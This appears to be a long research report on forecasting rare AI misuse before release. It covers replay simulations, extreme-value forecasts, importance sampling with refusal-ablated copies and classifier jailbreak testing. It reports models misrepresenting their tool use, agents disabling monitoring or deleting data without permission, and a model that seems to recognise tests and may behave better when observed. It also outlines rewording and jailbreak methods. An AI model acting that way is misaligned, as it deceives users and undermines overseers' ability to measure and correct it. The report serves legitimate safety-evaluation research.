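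Anthropic has concluded that classifiers are not enough for advanced biology because they cannot reliably distinguish legitimate experts from dangerous ones. It wants to offer the most powerful capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked, and to keep enough data to investigate them. That would probably reduce misuse, but it would also lower the selection ratio.

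## OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations

The more strictly a developer vets the users in a preview, the less their behaviour reveals about everyone else. But a developer with an older model on the market already has records of what everyone else asks for. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way of using these records, called Deployment Simulation, which takes real conversations with the old model, deletes the last reply, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. Such a replay can provide much of the information a preview would, without giving anyone access to the new model. Its sample of ordinary behaviour is far better than a preview's, but still too small for the rarest misuse,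 and it cannot include requests that nobody has made yet.

### How a replay works

1. The developer draws a random sample of messages that users sent to the old model. It keeps each message together with the conversation that led up to it, and deletes everything that came after.
2. The new model writes a reply to each message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated auditor reads the new replies and looks for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has listed yet.
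4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a set of instructions for a grader, another model that labels replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the developer runs the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compares the result with the forecast.

A replay thus keeps the arrival rate at its level under the old model and measures how often the new model complies. If the new model gives a dangerous answer, no user receives it.

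The sample is also better than its size suggests. A preview's messages come from a few thousand people at most, so they are far from independent, whereas 200,000 conversations drawn at random from hundreds of millions of users will come from nearly 200,000 different people. Those people were using the old model for their own purposes, so they had no reason to behave better than usual.

Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding tool Codex and all API traffic. Someone planning a fraud would probably have turned off data sharing or used a temporary chat. The activist who hacked political parties with Claude used stolen API keys, so the sample would have missed a similar operation run through OpenAI's API. Serious misuse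 is therefore probably underrepresented in the sample, with a selection ratio below 1, but nobody knows by how much.

About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, and the researchers used them to check their forecasts for that model after its release. They had based those forecasts on about 200,000 conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2.

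### Forecasts against outcomes

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour. Eleven are kinds of forbidden content, including hate, sexual content and help with crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty by the model, such as inventing search results. None of the 20 is specific to biological weapons or hacking.

At the most basic level, a developer deciding whether to release a model can use a forecast to learn which problems will get worse. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%). The replay was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed.

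The 54% figure slightly understates how well the usual test did. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where it recorded no failures for either model and so predicted no change. The replay did better on extremism, but with little evidence. It correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce more extremist content than GPT-5.2, with rates of 1.3 and 0.8 per 100,000 replies. In a sample of about 200,000, those rates differ by roughly one reply.

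OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the forecasts of actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. A developer could instead assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the published rates imply that this guess would also have had a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

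Williams and colleagues predicted that the replay would beat this guess overall, but it did not. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if that forecast were true. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two times in three.

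The table gives seven of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none | 1.6 times |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
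| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times | 5.1 times |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times | 2.5 times |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times | 3.2 times |

The replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This partly supports the method, because large changes matter most. But a developer can't know which categories will change that much until after release, so it can't decide in advance to trust the replay only for those.

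### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is the method's main discovery and also its worst forecast. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues later replayed that model's release and found that their automated audit would have caught the behaviour before release. It is the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they know of in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases, so the audit's perfect record consists of one fairly common behaviour, detected in hindsight.

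The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when the rate had tripled.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any gap must come from the simulated conditions. They then compared this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of using older conversations. The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without their effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they have since fixed.

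This result is encouraging for forecasts of ordinary behaviour. It also suggests that people's requests changed little between the two models, at least in ways that affected these 20 categories. But the models were released only three months apart, and behaviour common enough to measure in this sample is weak evidence of how a few attackers would react to a much stronger model.

### How far to trust the comparison

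OpenAI's announcement is generous in calling the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the replay software after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But the published results use the April forecasts, which came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

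The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the no-change guess (p = 0.64) or OpenAI's usual test (p = 0.13). At first, the April forecasts did much better against the usual test (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake that had made that test perform worse. Correcting it raised p to 0.047. The researchers had already seen the outcomes when they made the correction, so they warn against treating the corrected result as confirmation.

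Better software would not solve another problem, which is that the same grader labels both the replayed replies and the real ones. The reported errors therefore measure how well two sets of labels agree. If the grader misses half the help a model gives to criminals, both the forecast and the measured rate will be half of what they should be. The comparison won't reveal this error, because the grader's sensitivity $s$ cancels out. For deception, the grader reads the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reveal less of their intentions there.

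### Replays in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has also used replays in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described the method as experimental and some of its estimates as significantly biased. OpenAI had also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, so the replay supplemented a small preview instead of replacing it. The preview was still useful because partners can report problems that no grader was checking for.

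OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that the simulation had improved by July. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed the pipeline so much since April that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The method's greatest advantage over most safety tests is that developers can compare its forecasts with outcomes, and they lose that advantage if they change the measurements between the forecast and the check.

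OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, gives the best example of what a large sample adds. OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replay the same 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. At the same rates, 3,000 tasks would have produced about two flags for Astra and four for Sol, too few to tell the models apart.

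Replaying a coding task is harder than replaying a chat because the model has to run commands and read files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, so another model simulates those systems' responses. To check how realistic the simulation is, OpenAI gives a judge model a real attempt and a simulated one and has it pick the real one. For Astra, the judge mistook the simulated attempt for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

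Astra seems to have suspected that some of the replayed tasks were tests. Its reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI introduced the method, it considered the lack of such suspicion a major advantage. GPT-5.2 had classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but had recognised almost every traditional test. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, its 34 flags underestimate its misbehaviour in real use. OpenAI found a similar gap between the models after excluding every task in which either had voiced suspicion, but this cannot rule out unspoken suspicion.

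### A weaker version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's makers gave people free access to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if they agreed to have their chats published. These people may well have avoided sensitive subjects. The chats are also short. About two-thirds of those in the sample contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

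The forecasts were still surprisingly good. Williams and colleagues report that replays of 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44 on the three newest models, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the replays correctly identified which would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing. They also exposed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations were with models that predated the behavior. This is strong evidence that old conversations can expose new faults, as long as an ordinary request is enough to trigger them.

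The method's errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to models working with tools as in the other categories. The sample is also too small to reliably include rare events. Sheahan and Carroll included biological risk among their categories, but by the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing an event only if it happens at least once in about 33,000 conversations.

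Outsiders can use WildChat to compare companies, which they cannot do with private data. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 of its prompts. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This could mean that ordinary chats provide some information about severe risks. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common faults largely determine Petri's overall scores too. If so, the agreement is only weak evidence about severe misuse.

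### The smallest rates a replay can measure

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, a rate that corresponds to one case in the sample behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Even at that rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

Williams and colleagues set a stricter threshold for the claim that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They tested this claim on about 700,000 real conversations after release, assuming that their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, they allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Each kind would then have to appear about 20 times on average, or in about 0.003% of conversations (1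 in 35,000). They found no new kinds, but the test could not rule out behaviour rarer than that.

The table applies the detection formula to replays of two sizes. The last column assumes that 100 million users send 100 messages each and that the new model fails at the same rate in real use as in the replay.

| Rate of the failure | Chance of at least one in 200,000 replies | Chance of at least one in 1 million replies | Expected among 10 billion messages |
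|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35,000 | 99.7% | about 100% | 286,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 63% | 99% | 50,000 |
| 1 in a million | 18% | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 10% | 1,000 |

The last row is based on the researchers' example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one.

A developer could run a bigger replay, but it would need about 30 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing that failure. A large company may be able to afford this, which is an advantage over a preview, but it would still have to recognise the failure. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag about 3,000 harmless replies along with an average of three real failures.

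### Requests that nobody has made yet

People stop asking a model for things they learn it can't do. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Criminals using an older model that could not do this had little reason to ask it to carry out a whole attack. Their conversations would contain smaller requests, or none, so replaying those conversations with Astra would not show what the same people would ask Astra to do.

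Suppose one conversation in 10 million asks the old model to carry out a complete attack. After a more capable model comes out, word spreads and the rate rises to one in 100,000. Thirty million old conversations would give a fairly good estimate of the old rate, but that estimate would be 100 times too low for the new model. Sampling more old conversations would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

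Attackers also adapt to the model they are using. The records contain tricks devised against the old model, and the developer has probably trained the new one to resist many of them. Tricks that work on the new model will mostly appear once people can experiment with it. A replay also stops after one reply. If the old model refused a request and the user gave up, the records don't show what the user would have asked next had the new model agreed to help. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but those forecasts mostly concerned behaviour far more common than a weapons project.

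They accept the general point and write that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

For rare failures, they propose stratified sampling, which they have not yet tried with replays. The developer divides old conversations into groups, replays far more of the risky ones than their share of traffic would justify, and corrects for this afterwards. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of all conversations, and the new model fails in a share $f_g$ of that group, then the overall rate is

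$$\sum_g w_g f_g.$$

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns dangerous biology, and the once-in-10-million failure happens only in those. Within that group, it happens once in 10,000 conversations. Replaying 100,000 of them would produce about ten failures, and dividing the group's failure rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate. A random sample would need about 100 million replies to include as many failures. The developer would still have to search about 100 million old conversations to find 100,000 about dangerous biology, but a simple classifier could do that with little compute.

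The method works only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky. Anthropic's investigators could not see from any single chat that the dating apps were fraudulent, so a search for suspicious conversations would have left those chats in the large, thinly sampled remainder. If people have not yet asked for the help that only the new model can give, there are no such conversations to oversample, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that stratified sampling would not be enough. OpenAI therefore still considers red-teaming and other targeted tests necessary, since testers can write requests that no user has sent.

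## Forecasting rare outputs from small samples

So far, this report has counted a refusal as zero incidents. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse one dangerous request every time and another only 999 times in 1,000. A developer who samples each request once will usually see both refused. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, built a forecasting method that uses this difference in refusal rates to extract information about harmful answers from a sample that contains none. It is the strongest technical reply to the sample-size argument, although it answers only part of it.

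### Measuring how close a refusal came to failing

The method starts with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single try produces a specified harmful output. This probability can show that one refused request was much more likely than another to produce that output, which a yes-or-no result can't show.

A developer can measure how likely a model is to answer a prompt harmfully by generating many answers and counting the harmful ones. This takes a lot of computation when harmful answers are rare. If the harmful output is one exact sentence, the developer can calculate its probability without generating anything. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the developer multiplies the probabilities of the sentence's words in turn. This method works as well for one chance in a trillion as for one in ten, but it ignores every other way of conveying the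 same information.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model's most likely next word would be a particular rare word, given prompts drawn from a specified distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues that work for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Jones and colleagues moved from single words to whole behaviours, including help with weapons.

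### Extending a line from the ten riskiest requests

Suppose a developer has measured the elicitation probability for each of 1,000 requests and expects 100,000 requests after release. The riskiest request among the 100,000 will probably be riskier than any in the sample, and the developer wants to know by how much.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such questions. Engineers use it to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record. Its central theorem holds that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each elicitation probability $e$ into a score:

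$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln e).$$

A higher score means a riskier request. For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the chance of exceeding a score $\psi$ is

$$S(\psi) = 1-\exp(-\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\psi-\mu}{\beta}\right).$$

When $\psi$ is large, $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $1-\exp(-\varepsilon)$ is almost exactly $\varepsilon$. Taking logarithms gives

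$$\ln S(\psi) \approx -\frac{\psi-\mu}{\beta},$$

which is a straight line in $\psi$. If the maximum of many requests behaves like this, the upper tail of the individual scores is also a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = A\psi + B$. The score that one request in $n$ exceeds is the one where $S = 1/n$, so

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + B}{A}.$$

$A$ is negative, so the forecast score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues estimate $A$ and $B$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extend the line to the number of requests they expect.

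Suppose that the tenth riskiest of the 1,000 requests has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, the riskiest has 1 in 10,000, and the eight between them lie on the same line. Then about one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and about one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000.

| Number of requests | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability | Source |
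|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in a million | sample |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | sample |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

If the developer had sampled each of the 1,000 requests once, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would have been about 1 in 6,000. Yet the line implies that one of the next 100,000 requests will probably produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. It also implies a roughly 10% chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of those requests once.

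The forecast depends heavily on the top few scores, which vary by chance. If the riskiest request in the sample had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests, using a line through the same two points, would drop from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 3,000. Fitting the line to all ten points makes the forecast steadier, but ten is still a small number of points.

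### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous substances, 10 chemical and 9 biological. For each substance, a version of Claude tuned to comply with every request wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract a particular piece of information. The researchers split these prompts into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. They used the small sets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the large ones. They did this for two Claude models, both before and after safety training.

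The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would encourage a developer to release the model.

The forecasts that missed were far off on average. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Assuming that average and the 72% success rate cover the same forecasts, the other 28% would have to be off by an average of 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000 times, even if every successful forecast was off by a full factor of ten. Some of these misses may not matter much in practice, because most of the probabilities were for one exact sentence and were very small. Confusing one chance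 in a trillion with one in a billion would rarely change a decision.

A smaller test with real answers is more relevant to misuse. To produce and check the forecasts, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each, for a total of at least a million answers, and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts' average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. They gave the right warning in 75% of cases, and missed the other 25%, when no prompt in the sample drew out that information more than half the time but one in the larger set did.

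All these tests favoured the method because the same model, following the same instructions, generated both the evaluation prompts and the "deployment" prompts, so the small sample was representative by construction. The deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the samples. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of requests, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

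### When the sample lacks the riskiest kind of request

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts that real people had written and that were marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection that researchers had also used to test OpenAI's replays. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which came from two families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

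In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. Because extending a line only eightfold produced this error, the size of an extrapolation is a poor guide to its reliability.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the tail is straight. If it curves upwards, the riskiest requests will be worse than the line predicts. The second is that the sample includes the riskiest kinds of request. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 requests would contain about ten. If the smaller sample contains none, the developer could measure the elicitation probability of every request in it perfectly and still have no evidence of the trick.

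Forecasting helps because a developer no longer has to see a harmful answer, but the developer still has to see the kind of request that produces one. The rule of three applies to kinds of request as it does to incidents. If 1,000 representative requests contain no example of a trick, the trick could still make up as much as 0.3% of requests after release.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst failures lie closer to the forecast line. They tested this on a game in which users try to extract a secret password. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far rarer. Without a safeguard against raising the risk, training still made the forecast more accurate, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%, which shows that a model can become easier to predict by failing more reliably.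 The training also needs samples of the rare attacks, so it does not help with a trick the developer has never seen.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Forecasting requires an elicitation probability for each request, and measuring one by sampling the model directly may take tens of thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number needed with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe copy of the model that often gives harmful answers, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the difference between the copy and the original.

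To make the copy, they compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and partly removed the pattern associated with refusing. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives a particular answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the copy gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if a judge model rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ answers from the copy, the estimate is

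$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so half the time. Suppose also that the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each particular harmful answer. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer, so they add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's actual rate. If the developer had drawn the 500 answers from the original model, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

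Angell and colleagues report that the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

They also showed why single answers are misleading. They gave five small, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. The table compares each model's most likely answer to each request with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

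| Model | Requests whose most likely answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B once per request would have concluded that it refused almost everything, but someone who repeated each request thousands of times could get a harmful answer to about three-quarters of them.

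With 10,000 answers per request, even rare errors by the judge could in principle explain much of this rise. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made fewer such errors. Even if every flag on Olmo's answers was mistaken, the false-positive rate was only about 1 in 50,000. If the judge was equally reliable on Llama's answers, false alarms could account for at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points.

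Small changes in wording matter as much as repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to disguise it. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to its most dangerous rewording. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original wording produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of these requests, and the most dangerous rewording did so for 61%. The elicitation probability of one wording is therefore a poor guide to what a user would get by rewording the request.

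Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the worst risk among requests they had held back, and the predictions were close. But they had randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests between the evaluation set and the held-back set, so nearly every held-back rewording had another rewording of the same request in the evaluation set. The result shows that the method can predict responses to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting responses to a new kind of request.

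### Harmful answers the copy does not give

Importance sampling can fail without any visible sign if the unsafe copy doesn't produce all the important kinds of harmful answer that the original might give. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

Suppose again that the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, but that half of these answers are of a type the copy gives only once in 100,000 tries. In 500 samples from the copy, the developer will almost certainly see only the other type, and the estimate will be half the true value. About one time in 200, the type the copy rarely gives will turn up, and the estimate will be about 100 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a developer who runs the test once will probably get an estimate that looks stable but is too low.

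In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) independently tested the Angell method on Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples, its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm. The largest error is a factor of 2.3, which is small compared with the errors in forecasting from one set of requests to another. The reference value in that category came from about 25 harmful answers, so it was itself uncertain by about a fifth.

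Liu and colleagues' own method uses the original model rather than an unsafe copy. It starts many answers, then pauses at intervals to duplicate those that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. It keeps track of how much probability each surviving answer represents. Its errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%.

Liu and colleagues' method also has an advantage when a developer changes its definition of harm. In a test on toxic stories, they lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the samples, then reused those samples. The Angell method's estimate was then 58% too low because its copy had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The better versions of Liu and colleagues' method were off by about 2% or less. Reusing old samples would be useful because previews are good at revealing failures that nobody had listed.

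For still rarer events, Yang and colleagues adjust the weights of the copy in repeated rounds of training. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they do not need examples of the harmful output to build the copy. They estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, defined by whether certain words or word fragments appeared, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. They used small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so much computing. It is unknown whether the method would be as accurate at estimating how often a leading model would help with a weapon. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, February 2026) described the whole field as "still in its infancy". Later work has tested these methods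 mostly on small models or simple events.

### Compliance without arrival

Importance sampling measures the compliance rate $c$ for requests the developer already has, but not the arrival rate $a$, which is how often malicious users turn up. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries. If ten people each try 100 times, there is about a 10% chance that any of them gets an answer. If 10,000 people each try 100 times, the model will give about 100 harmful answers at the same rate per try.

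Jones and colleagues' forecast can in principle account for how often dangerous requests arrive, because a random sample of all public requests would, on average, contain them at the same rate as public use. In their misuse tests, however, every prompt was an attempt to get dangerous information. The forecasts therefore give the risk per 90,000 attempts, and a developer would still need to know how long it will take users to make that many.

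*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of prompts matters. The researchers measured how often models gave extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are not misuse. Their method needs no access to a model's internals. It keeps the tenth of prompts with the worst answers, varies them, keeps the worst tenth again, and multiplies the fractions to estimate the probability of such answers. Using at most 3,700 queries per model, they estimated that the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was about 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1 in 76 for GPT-5.4.

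The prompts were strings of words generated from another model's vocabulary, and switching to a different model for this step changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the probability of an overlong answer was 55% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues caution that their figures are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence". The same caution applies to any elicitation probability averaged over prompts that a researcher invented.

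### Could a preview supply the requests?

Jones and colleagues suggest running small beta tests to collect representative requests. This is a good idea for failures that ordinary requests can trigger, because preview users write the way people actually write, and a developer can sample each request thousands of times without involving the users again. Their forecasts were also much more accurate for a failure of this kind. They tested whether instructions for everyday jobs would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by about 15% on average, although the model only had to answer multiple-choice questions.

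Preview traffic can help forecast rare misuse if it includes some dangerous requests, even if the model refused them all, because the developer can sample new answers to those requests. In the earlier example with a compliance rate of 1 in 1,000, a preview of 3,000 users included about 30 malicious users, and the model probably refused them all. If each had made one request, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 10% on the compliance rate. If the developer then sampled each request 10,000 times, it would expect about 300 harmful answers and could estimate the compliance rate for those requests well. Importance sampling could do the same with far fewer answers.

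But if only one user in 100,000 is malicious, a preview of that size will very probably produce no dangerous requests for the developer to sample, even with no vetting. The developer could still measure the elicitation probabilities of harmless requests, but the model's answers to a question about a tax return reveal almost nothing about how it would respond to a practised attacker. Schwarzer and Niekum point out more generally that if a model's scores on common requests carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can predict the rare scores from the common ones.

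Even the 30 malicious users might be too few for a forecast. The method uses the ten highest scores and treats them as independent, but one persistent user who sent 50 versions of the same trick could supply all ten. The forecast would then be based on a single attacker's skill. Vetting would make this worse, because a selection ratio of 0.1 would leave about three malicious users in the preview instead of 30, and perhaps not the most capable ones.

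These methods also cannot score some kinds of misuse. Both need a rule for deciding whether an answer is harmful, but the replies Claude wrote for the fraudulent dating apps looked harmless individually. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. They suggest extending the method to longer conversations by simulating the user, but the result would then depend on how well the simulation imitates a criminal.

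A developer therefore has to get most of its dangerous requests elsewhere, for example by replaying past traffic or paying red-teamers. A preview can add wordings that the testers had not thought of, which is valuable because wording matters so much. But the simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' work did not adapt to refusals as real attackers do.

Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and estimate how much longer the release could continue at low risk. The first weeks would include requests from people who could not or would not join a preview. This would fix much of the problem with the sample, provided that the developer can restrict the model again before the predicted outputs appear.

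## Testing a misuse filter on attackers and on ordinary traffic

A developer building a misuse filter needs dangerous requests as much as a forecaster does, because it has to learn which attacks get through. It also needs to know how often the filter blocks harmless requests, which it can learn from a preview's well-behaved users. Anthropic has published results on both for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It paid people to attack the classifiers and also ran them on ordinary traffic.

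### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which two classifiers guard Claude. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. Anthropic has a language model write many prompts and answers about each subject, then trains the classifiers on them. It adds harmless requests collected from contractors so that the classifiers also learn not to block requests like these.

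A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks in a set while keeping wrongful refusals on public collections of harmless requests below fixed limits. This required data on both attacks and harmless requests.

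The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that each defeat the safeguards across many different harmful requests. A novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an attack that works on one question in ten is much less useful than one that works on nearly all of them.

### An invited bounty and an open challenge

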